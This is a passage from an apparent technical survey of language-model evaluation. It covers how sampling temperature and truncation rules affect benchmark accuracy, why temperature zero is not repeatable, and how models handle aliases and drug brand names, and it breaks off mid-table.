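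Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest Factual Robustness Scores of the five models Fastowski and colleagues tested, and they were also the two most fragile models in La Rosa's study. Qwen2.5 7B was among La Rosa's robust models, and the 3B and 14B models from the same family scored higher than both Llamas. The low Llama scores may therefore come largely from a general weakness at high temperatures and less from how firmly the models hold particular facts.

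Knowledge and reasoning may still account for some of the loss. La Rosa compared the answers that models did finish at temperature 1.3 with greedy answers to the same questions. Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 were within two points of their greedy accuracy, though only 19 of Llama's 150 responses were in the required format. Hermes was 16 points lower, and the robust Mistral 7B was 21 points lower. High temperatures seem to have made these two models give more wrong answers as well as more unfinished ones.

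The main test used only 50 questions from each benchmark, and the MMLU-Pro questions were all about business. La Rosa repeated the temperature test on 50 questions from all 14 subjects with three of the models. Llama 3.1 lost 43 points, while Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B lost 6 and 7, so Llama's much larger drop doesn't depend on the questions being about business.

### Removing the improbable tokens

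Truncation samplers discard improbable tokens before drawing one. If a high temperature has destroyed a model's access to what it knows, discarding the tail shouldn't help much. If the tail itself is the problem, accuracy should recover. La Rosa tested four of these rules:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable tokens | 40 |
| Top-p | The smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p | 0.95 |
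| Min-p | Every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability | 0.05 |
| Top-nσ | Every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest | 1.0 |

Top-p can fail at high temperatures because the set it keeps grows as the distribution flattens. In the example with 50,000 improbable tokens, top-p keeps only the right token and its rival at a temperature of 1. At 1.3, those two account for 54% of the probability, so top-p adds about 44,600 of the improbable tokens to reach 95%. Min-p keeps only the right token and its rival at both temperatures, which gives the right token an 82% chance at 1.3.

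With top-p and min-p, it also matters whether the software applies the temperature before or after it chooses which tokens to keep. If it chooses the tokens first, a higher temperature can't bring in more of them. Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens in either order, because dividing every logit by the same number changes neither their ranking nor their relative spread.

Llama 3.1 8B had the most to recover. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy at 1.3, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, was:

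| Sampling rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.0% |
| Top-p, after temperature | 16.0% |
| Top-k | 26.8% |
| Top-p, before temperature | 37.5% |
| Min-p, after temperature | 39.5% |
| Top-nσ | 48.8% |

Without truncation, the model scored 47.8% at temperature 0.7, so top-nσ recovered all the accuracy lost at the higher temperature. La Rosa tested truncation on four fragile models, and the best rule brought each model's accuracy on both benchmarks to within six percentage points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a user who chose one in advance would probably recover less.

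A truncation sampler contains no facts about business or mathematics, so the model must still have had the information it needed to answer. A rule that kept only the top token would cancel out the high temperature, because it would be the same as greedy decoding. But min-p at 0.05 keeps every token at least a twentieth as likely as the top one. If Llama had given right and wrong answers similar probabilities, the wrong ones would still have been available, yet min-p recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The remaining fifth could come from plausible alternatives or from bad tokens that met the threshold.

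Robust models also collapse if the temperature is high enough. At 2.0, the highest temperature Fastowski and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93% to 2% on GSM8K without truncation, and Gemma 3 12B fell from 92% to 8%. With top-nσ truncation, these two models and Llama 3.1 each kept more than half of their original accuracy on both benchmarks. Truncation changes how tokens are sampled, not what a model knows, so the collapse without it probably doesn't show that these models' knowledge of school arithmetic is weak.

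Truncation matters less at everyday temperatures. On the six robust models that La Rosa tested with samplers, the largest gain at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points, although the data don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. The choice of sampler may matter more for longer or harder work. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that changing only the sampler, at the same temperature, cut the share of benchmark issues a model resolved from 62% to zero. It recommends stating the full sampler configuration, including the order of the steps, with every benchmark result for an open model, since the temperature alone isn't enough to repeat the experiment.

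### Little change at ordinary temperatures

Most uses of language models keep the temperature at 1 or below, where the effects are usually small. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice questions at temperatures from 0.0 to 1.6 and found no statistically significant effect between 0.0 and 1.0. Fastowski and colleagues say their own results contradict this finding, but they misstate it as covering the whole range up to 1.6. The results need not conflict, since a model can be stable up to 1 and collapse by 2.

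A newer comparison by Pan and colleagues supports the finding of little change. They put their 1,094 questions, on which published sources disagree, to four open models at temperatures of 0 and 1. "Complete recall" means that the model gave all the published answers and no wrong one:

| Model | Complete recall at 0 | Complete recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 20.9% | 20.7% |
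| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% |

None of the differences was significant in McNemar's test. These are obscure facts that the models often failed to recall in full, so one might have expected a higher temperature to cause more errors. The result is limited because Pan and colleagues kept all other sampling settings fixed, and their standard settings for the Qwen and Gemma models include top-p and top-k, which would have removed most low-probability tokens. The totals also don't show how many individual answers flipped.

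When a model answers from documents, temperature again matters less than the choice of model. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Roig generated the documents from a database, which supplied the right answers. Some questions were about things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, a typical model's overall accuracy differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

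Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, or 60%. That is a strong result for zero, because with four settings compared, it would have come first only about 25% of the time if temperature made no difference. Roig, however, takes the result as a warning that zero isn't always best.

The same problem undermines Roig's claim that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. Temperature zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of the combinations. The three higher settings shared the other 53%, about 18% each on average, so zero had the lowest rate more often than the average higher setting. The 25% expected by chance is only approximate, because the eight runs at zero were probably much alike. Their average would then be less reliable than the average of eight varied runs, and more likely to rank first or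 last.

Roig's evidence on endless loops is more convincing. With very long documents, models at temperature zero sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. With about 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.59% of responses at temperature zero and 0.05% at a temperature of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens, the rate fell from 14% to 2%. Once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating, while a little randomness can break the pattern.

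Llama 3.1 8B produced runaway text at both temperature zero, where it repeated itself, and 1.3, where it wrote nonsense. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found the same two extremes in GPT-2 and Pythia. Neither the repetition nor the nonsense is a sign of missing knowledge.

Some models get worse as the temperature rises from 0 to 1. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models answered from a given text, most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02, but Falcon-7B fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. In La Rosa's main run, Hermes lost 11 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.0, though it lost nothing in a second run. The Hermes results make La Rosa's statement that 12 of the 13 models held their accuracy at practical temperatures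 less certain.

### Why short answers and long reasoning differ

Every extra token is another chance to draw a bad one. La Rosa's models typically wrote 212 tokens for a GSM8K problem and 398 for an MMLU-Pro question at a temperature of 0.7. If each token had the same small chance of being a bad draw, the chance of at least one in the whole response would be:

| Chance of a bad draw per token | 5 tokens | 212 tokens | 398 tokens |
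|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 19% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 88% | 98% |

A model may recover from a single bad token, but that token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, and strange text can make further bad draws more likely. This would explain why the degenerate responses in La Rosa's study began sensibly and then turned into noise until they reached the limit. It also fits the finding that each of the three models tested up to a temperature of 2.0 collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, although the benchmarks differ in more than length. La Rosa cites another explanation from Troshin and colleagues, who attribute worse performance in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions.

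A five-token answer is too short for this kind of runaway, so accuracy declines steadily in a short test, while the text collapses in a long one. The choice of questions also makes the decline look larger. Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right at temperature zero, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. In an ordinary test, some wrong answers become right by chance and offset part of the loss.

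The effect of temperature depends on more than length. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) had models write code to simulate mechanical systems, such as pendulums and simple vehicles, at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models showed almost no change, while Ministral 3 14B fell from 54% to 42%. GPT-OSS 20B improved at higher temperatures when set to medium reasoning effort.

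However, reasoning doesn't always keep accuracy stable as temperature rises. When La Rosa tested Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 56% at a temperature of 0.7 to 46% at 1.3, compared with a fall of less than 3 points with the mode off. The test with reasoning on used only 25 questions, and 1.3 is above the range that Gerstmayr and colleagues tested.

### Measuring confidence without the noise

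Measuring how firmly a model holds a short answer often doesn't require a high temperature. Sampling many answers at a temperature of 1 is a slow way to estimate the model's own probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) demonstrates this in a simulated shopping study with 1,000 runs at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, the average probability the model assigned to one brand almost matched the share of runs in which it chose that brand, but the sampled choices varied much more. Above 1.8, the model's responses became erratic and nonsensical.

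The probability of the right answer relative to its main rivals is a better measure of how firmly a model holds that answer than the temperature at which the model stops giving it. However, a model can word the same answer in several ways, which makes its probability harder to measure, and many commercial services don't release the probabilities. If sampling is the only option, a temperature of 1 or below avoids most of the very unlikely tokens, and a tight truncation rule removes more of them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that higher temperatures did not consistently help software detect hallucinations, because they also added variation unrelated to hallucinations.

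At any temperature, scoring should separate false answers from nonsense and unfinished text. La Rosa's work suggests a simple check that needs no answer key, which is to run the same questions at 0.7 and 1.3 and count how many responses hit the length limit or lack a properly stated answer. La Rosa treated a jump of 20 points in either count as one sign of a fragile model. For such a model, a fall in accuracy at high temperatures is weak evidence of which facts it knows.

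## Is temperature zero a neutral, repeatable setting?

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token. They do this to avoid sampling noise, expecting that one run per question will be enough and that anyone who repeats the test will get the same answers. But identical requests often produce different text even at zero. Even when the text is the same every time, the score can differ from the one the model would get at its default temperature.

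### How identical requests get different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

The same request can produce slightly different logits at different times, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A common earlier explanation was that chips run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*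 (2025) that this is not the main cause, because language models rarely use operations that work this way.

Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.99, and a rounding difference raises the second to 10.01. If these were the only two tokens, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 would barely change, falling from 50.2% to 49.8%. At temperature zero, it would fall from 100% to 0%. The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer can change too.

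According to Morph (2026), a company that sells code-editing models, He and colleagues sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. They then switched to batch-invariant code, which does the arithmetic in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions matched. Morph puts the overhead of full repeatability at about 34%.

Eighty distinct texts could contain fewer than 80 distinct answers, since many may differ only in wording. Near-ties are also less likely to occur in short answers. In the batching test described earlier, only about 0.2% of the choices changed.

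Anyone who runs an open model can process requests one at a time or use batch-invariant code. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control the batch. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, lists hardware and the service's behaviour as further sources of variation. Some services let customers fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service then makes only a "best effort" to repeat the response.

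### How zero changes the score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Miller's argument uses two invented true/false tests in which the model answers with a single token. Let x be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly at temperature 1.

In the first test, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 1/2, and the variance of x across questions is

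∫₀¹ x² dx − (1/2)² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer, so every x above 1/2 becomes 1 and every x below 1/2 becomes 0. The average is still 1/2, but the variance is now 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, three times as large.

Asking the same questions again can't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. At a temperature of 1, the randomness of individual answers adds x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This is twice the variance from the choice of questions, so the variance from a model's outputs can be the larger of the two.

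With one answer per question, the total at a temperature of 1 is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, exactly the same as at zero. This is true more generally, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of μ(1 − μ), where μ is its average. If the average stays the same, changing the temperature can't make a single run more or less precise. The default setting has an advantage only when the researcher collects several answers per question and averages them:

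| Setting | Variance per question | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, any number of answers | 1/4 | 1.58 points |
| Temperature 1, one answer | 1/4 | 1.58 |
| Temperature 1, two answers | 1/6 | 1.29 |
| Temperature 1, four answers | 1/8 | 1.12 |
| Temperature 1, six answers | 1/9 | 1.05 |
| Temperature 1, unlimited answers | 1/12 | 0.91 |

In Miller's second test, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average is 2/3. An even spread of width w has a variance of w²/12, which here is (2/3)²/12 = 1/27. At temperature zero, the model is right on every question where x is above 1/2. The share of such questions is

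(1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 3/4

The measured accuracy therefore rises from 67% to 75%, although the model is the same. The variance across questions rises to 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, about five times 1/27. (Miller prints the share as 1/4 at one point, but the stated average of 3/4 shows that this is a slip.)

Temperature zero can also lower a score. If x were spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, accuracy would fall from 33% to 25%. Each figure would be correct for its own temperature, but it is a mistake to present accuracy at zero as the accuracy users will get at the default. Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to study the model at the new temperature.

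Real tests probably show smaller effects than these. Models are close to certain on many questions, and rounding a 98% chance up to 100% changes little. In the earlier example with an average accuracy of 70% and a σ of 0.4, the randomness of individual answers accounts for 0.05 of a total variance of 0.21, so unlimited resampling would remove less than a quarter of it, compared with two-thirds in Miller's first test. Renze and Guven found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, which also suggests that the average usually changes little.

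The effect of temperature zero is harder to predict for long answers, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the first leads to a wrong answer and the other two to the right one, sampling is right 60% of the time, while greedy decoding is always wrong because it always takes the first.

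### One answer at zero or several at the default?

Temperature zero is most useful in paired tests, such as asking the same question with two names. Suppose an alias makes no difference and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's first test. With one sampled answer for each name, the chance of a flip is 2x(1 − x), so on average a third of the questions would flip because of random sampling alone. At zero, only a few near-ties would flip. A researcher who can collect only one answer for each version will usually see a real effect more clearly at zero.

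A changed answer at temperature zero shows only that a different answer has become the most probable. If an alias lowers the chance of the right answer from 95% to 55%, the model gives the same answer both times. If it lowers the chance from 51% to 49%, the answer flips. Several samples at the default setting would reveal the large change and show that the other was small.

When the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, Miller recommends using the probability of the right token as the score. This removes the randomness of sampling without changing the temperature. In the first test, it cuts the variance by two-thirds with only one run per question.

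If the model reasons in writing before answering, Miller recommends drawing several samples at the unchanged temperature, until the remaining randomness is small compared with the spread between questions. In the table above, most of the improvement comes from the first four to six answers. Repeated samples also give a better estimate of how often users will see a particular error, because one greedy answer can't show that a model makes a mistake one time in ten. Temperature zero makes more sense if the finished product will run at zero, though Roig's results suggest checking for endless loops when the documents are very long.

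### Which commercial models accept a temperature?

On many current commercial models, testers can no longer choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out the temperature unless the reasoning effort is "none", a setting that two of the models lack. A user-made table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that GPT-5.2 also accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none".

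Anthropic began rejecting non-default temperatures with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The Claude entries below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. The entries for the two Gemini models come from a developer's blog post, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, which reports the rule in Google's guide.

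| Models | What happens if a request sets the temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI doesn't support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | It works only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Some values cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | It causes an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | It can cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Any non-default value causes an error |
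| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It apparently still works |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it |

The entry for Sonnet 4.6 is an inference. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that the model's text might lack a watermark if a request sets a non-default temperature, which implies that such requests still work.

An ignored setting is more likely to mislead a tester than an error is. A researcher could run Gemini 3.6 Flash at ten temperatures, get similar accuracy each time and conclude that the model is very robust, when all ten runs used the same setting. The software vendor EvoLink quotes Google as planning to return an error in future model generations, which would at least make the problem visible.

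The effect of a temperature setting can also depend on the service used to reach the model. Anthropic's own service rejects a non-default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting and lets the request through. Researchers can check for this before a full temperature test by sending one open-ended request many times at the lowest and highest settings. If the answers vary equally at both, the setting may have no effect.

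### What testers can still measure

Masking and renaming tests still work on models whose temperature can't be changed, because the tests change only the input. The tester can ask each version of a question several times and compare how often the answers are right. The rerun controls described earlier become essential, since the tester can't turn off sampling. These models can still answer consistently, though. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely changed its answers when Ok and colleagues reran their questions.

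Repeated sampling also gives a rough measure of how consistently a model gives an answer, though a small number of samples can mislead. If a model has a 74% chance of answering correctly each time, about one in twenty sets of ten samples will be all correct.

Nobody outside the company can measure such a model's accuracy with greedy decoding or find its breaking temperature, which is needed to calculate its Factual Robustness Score. Outsiders also can't easily separate the variation due to sampling from the variation due to batching, because they can't remove either. OpenAI withholds token probabilities under the same conditions as the temperature setting, so outsiders can't use Miller's lower-compute method or calculate KL divergence directly. Comparisons with older models are also harder if a benchmark tested those models at temperature zero, because its new scores will reflect changes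 in both setting and model.

GPT-6.1 Terra lets a tester regain control of the temperature by switching off reasoning, but the model may perform much worse in that mode, as GPT-5.2 did on Clarke and colleagues' marginal queries. Varying the reasoning effort is not a substitute for varying the temperature. Effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, so a change in accuracy could come from better or worse reasoning and wouldn't show how close the model had been to choosing another answer.

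## Does a model keep its facts when an entity goes by another name?

A renaming test needs pairs of names that refer to the same thing. If the two names refer to different things, swapping them changes the question, and the test wrongly counts a different answer as the model's error.

### Where the other names come from

Most tests take names from reference sources built for other purposes. Wikipedia's redirects often have a label for the kind of name, such as a birth name or a misspelling. Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, gives each entity a default label and a list of aliases. For medicines, a US government catalogue called RxNorm links brand names to generic ones, and the DrugBank database lists synonyms.

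These lists need a lot of checking. For *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm and ended with 525 pairs. Some brand names were ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", which a search-and-replace program would have changed everywhere. Others belonged to veterinary products, or to creams when the original drug was intravenous. Insulin is both a medicine and a hormone the body makes, so a brand name would be wrong in a sentence about the pancreas. Physicians reviewed the rewritten questions and removed those that no longer made sense.

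Ambiguous aliases are a common problem. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) reports that 3.4% of the alternative place names in its test set referred to more than one place. Drugs in different classes can also share a brand name, so when *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) used a language model to list the brand names of psychiatric drugs, the prompt had to specify drugs for illnesses of the nervous system.

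If a name is ambiguous, an answer that seems wrong may be correct for something else with the same name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 49 names that can refer to different types of thing, such as "Apple", which can mean a company or a fruit. The models chose the intended meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave few clues.

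Other aliases reveal the answer, as Pelé's full name does in a question about his birth name. Some names are also valid only for certain periods. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was called Zaire from 1971 to 1997, so swapping the two names is harmless in a question about the country's longest river but can change the answer to one about its president.

An entity's canonical name can sound less natural than its aliases. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Wikidata's default Russian label for Tolstoy is "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which reads like an entry on an official form. A model might therefore do better with an alias just because the sentence sounds more natural. In that study, though, the fluency of the whole prompt mattered more than the choice of name.

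### RedirectQA

Nishida and colleagues built the dataset RedirectQA, published in April 2026, from Wikipedia's redirects. They took facts of 16 types from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation, and left out entities whose Wikipedia pages had no views in a year. They then looked up each entity's redirects. Some redirects aren't alternative names, since a book's title may lead to the article on its author, so they picked 33 categories of redirects that clearly contain other forms of the same name.

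The result covers 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. The pairs fall into three types, with a small overlap:

| Type of alias | Pairs | Example | How often both names gave the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Least often |
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Most often |
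| Common errors | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Usually in between |

Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models. Ten have public training data: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2. The other three were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Each prompt contained 15 solved examples about other kinds of fact. Only the first line of the output counted, and the open models could write at most 15 tokens, so they had no room to work out who an alias referred to.

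Every model gave some answers that flipped between right and wrong when the entity's name changed. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more consistent. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long forms of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they contain useful clues, and some may partly give away the answer. A second wording of each question produced much the same pattern.

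Pythia-12B correctly called the French musician David Guetta a DJ but said that "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. It also called the baseball player Stan Coveleski an actor when one letter of his name was changed. Wikipedia's preferred title is not always the name that works best for a model, though. Pythia-12B called a Spanish footballer a baseball player when given his full name, José García Castro, but named the right sport when given his nickname, "Pepillo II".

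The most detailed published count comes from a pilot with Pythia-12B on PopQA, an older set of questions about entities. The researchers added aliases from Wikipedia and compared 14,489 pairs. One of the four numbers below follows from the other three and the total:

| | Right with alias | Wrong with alias |
|---|---|---|
| Right with canonical name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong with canonical name | 608 | 6,775 |

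The flip rate is 23.7%, but this understates how often Pythia lost a fact when the name changed, because it got nearly half of the pairs wrong with both names and so had no correct answer to lose. Of the pairs it answered correctly with the canonical name, it got 40% wrong with the alias. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 34%. Most flips were from right to wrong, unlike those in the invented example used earlier to explain McNemar's test.

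Still, the model got 608 pairs right only with the alias, about one in eight of its correct answers under an alias. Some of these were probably lucky guesses. Football is a good guess for any athlete with a Spanish nickname, so a correct answer for "Pepillo II" doesn't prove that the model had stored a fact about the man.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Nishida and colleagues didn't compare the aliases with a harmless edit of the same size elsewhere in the question. The spelling variants, a rough substitute, caused fewer flips, but they also change less text. The ambiguity check also compared aliases only with other entities' main labels, not with their aliases, so it could miss an initialism shared by two organisations if neither has it as a label. RedirectQA includes 977 pairs based on surnames and 395 on given names, which many people share. Part of the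 weak result for other names and abbreviations may come from questions with more than one reasonable answer.

### One record per name or one per entity?

Suppose a model has read a lot about Pelé, nearly all of it under that name. If it stores facts separately for each name, this reading won't help with a question about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". If it has one record for the man, every text about him should help, provided the model can get from the name to the record. ("Record" is only a convenient word here, since a model's facts are in its weights and not in a list.)

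The flips are consistent with both accounts. An alias might fail because it has no record of its own, or because its link to a shared record is weak. But the accounts differ on how accuracy should depend on the training text. If the model has one record per name, accuracy should depend on how often that name appeared. If it has one record per entity, accuracy should also depend on how often the entity appeared under its other names.

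Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models with public training data. A program scanned the text and linked each mention to an entity. Name frequency is the number of times an entity is mentioned under one exact name, and entity frequency is the total under all its names. They could only use cases where both were above zero. For Pythia and OpenSciRef, that left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of name and fact.

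Names and entities that appeared more often both had higher accuracy. But a famous entity usually has a common name, so either frequency could be standing in for the other. A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third can explain. If E is the logarithm of entity frequency, N the logarithm of name frequency and A the accuracy, then the partial correlation between N and A, with E held fixed, is

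(r_NA − r_EN × r_EA) / √((1 − r_EN²)(1 − r_EA²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two of them. For Pythia-12B and canonical names, r_NA was 0.197 and r_EA was 0.244. The published results imply that r_EN was about 0.83. The formula then gives

(0.197 − 0.83 × 0.244) / √((1 − 0.83²)(1 − 0.244²)) ≈ −0.01

Among entities with the same total number of mentions, then, it made no difference how many of those mentions used the canonical name. Swapping the roles of E and N gives about 0.15, so entity frequency still mattered when name frequency was fixed. The results for aliases were more mixed:

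| Model and type of name | Entity frequency, with name frequency fixed | Name frequency, with entity frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, alias | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 1B, alias | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B, canonical | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, alias | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Nishida and colleagues conclude from these figures that models neither keep a fully separate record for each alias nor keep a single record that every name reaches equally well, but do something in between. Mentions of the entity under other names helped every model, which shouldn't happen if the records were fully separate. The alias's own frequency usually mattered too, so the names don't seem to give equal access to one shared record.

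That seems right, but the evidence is weak. A partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The program that linked names to entities also makes mistakes, probably more often with rare aliases. Errors in the name counts would make name frequency look less important and could shift some of its effect to entity frequency. In the OLMo 2 family, the alias's own frequency mattered more as model size increased, while the entity's frequency mattered less, so the balance may differ again in much larger models.

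*LMEnt* (2025) examined training passages that mention both the subject of a fact and its answer. It separated passages that name both explicitly from those that use a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president". The results suggest that the form of the mention, and not only how often an entity appears, affects whether a model learns the fact.

Model editing offers a more direct test, because a researcher can change a fact under one name and see whether it changes under another. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, then asking it about the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editing methods, includes the same kind of check. If the new fact appears under both names, they must share something in the model. If it appears only under the edited name, the result is harder to interpret, because the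 edit may have attached the new fact to the wording of that name even though the original fact was shared.

### A neuron for each entity?

If a model has one record per entity, some part of its network might respond to that entity under any name. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons (units of the feed-forward networks inside a model's layers) that do this. They gave models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. For each of 200 popular entities, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently.

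Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest results. For 99% of the entities, the chosen neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Reversing the activity of the neuron chosen for Barack Obama reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while its recall about Trump hardly changed. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the neuron this way damaged recall about the entity without breaking the model.

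They also tried the opposite, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average internal vector of many entities, and then switching on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its five most likely continuations 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they used the average vector alone or another entity's neuron. The 63% is probably somewhat high because they chose the best activation strength separately for each entity.

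The same neuron ranked first for most spellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" written in several scripts. The last two results are the most impressive because those forms share little or no spelling. But these are hand-picked, very famous examples, not a broad sample of aliases like the one in RedirectQA.

In the full list of 200 entities, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the neurons at the end of the name, so some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than a particular entity. Sharing a neuron could cause mistakes, because the facts about Spain's capital are very different from those about a football club.

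The finding also carried over poorly to other models:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the activation test | Same neuron under another form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Most forms shown |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

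The last column is based on only a few names per model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, gave weaker results. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as a real phenomenon that depends on the model.

Models without such neurons may still represent entities in an organised way, spread over many neurons. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral arrange their internal vectors for entities in similar patterns. An entity's fame probably matters too. According to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), a model can reproduce a common name in full from the vector at its last token, but can't do this for a rarer name. Evidence from 200 famous entities may therefore be a poor guide to the obscure ones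 that models are most likely to fail to recognise by an alias.

### Brand names in medical exams

Drugs are a good subject for renaming tests because patients and doctors often use different names for the same product. Chatbots also vary the names they use. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline. The brand name Zoloft appeared in 17% of these replies to clinicians and 35% of those to patients asking for themselves.

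The best-known test is RABBITS, which Gallifant and colleagues made by replacing generic names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions. It has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Across 23 models from 2024 or earlier, accuracy fell by 4 points on average. The abstract describes a "consistent" drop of 1% to 10%, but the full results are less tidy. Averaged over the two exams, the largest drop was 8.6 points, and two models improved:

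| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
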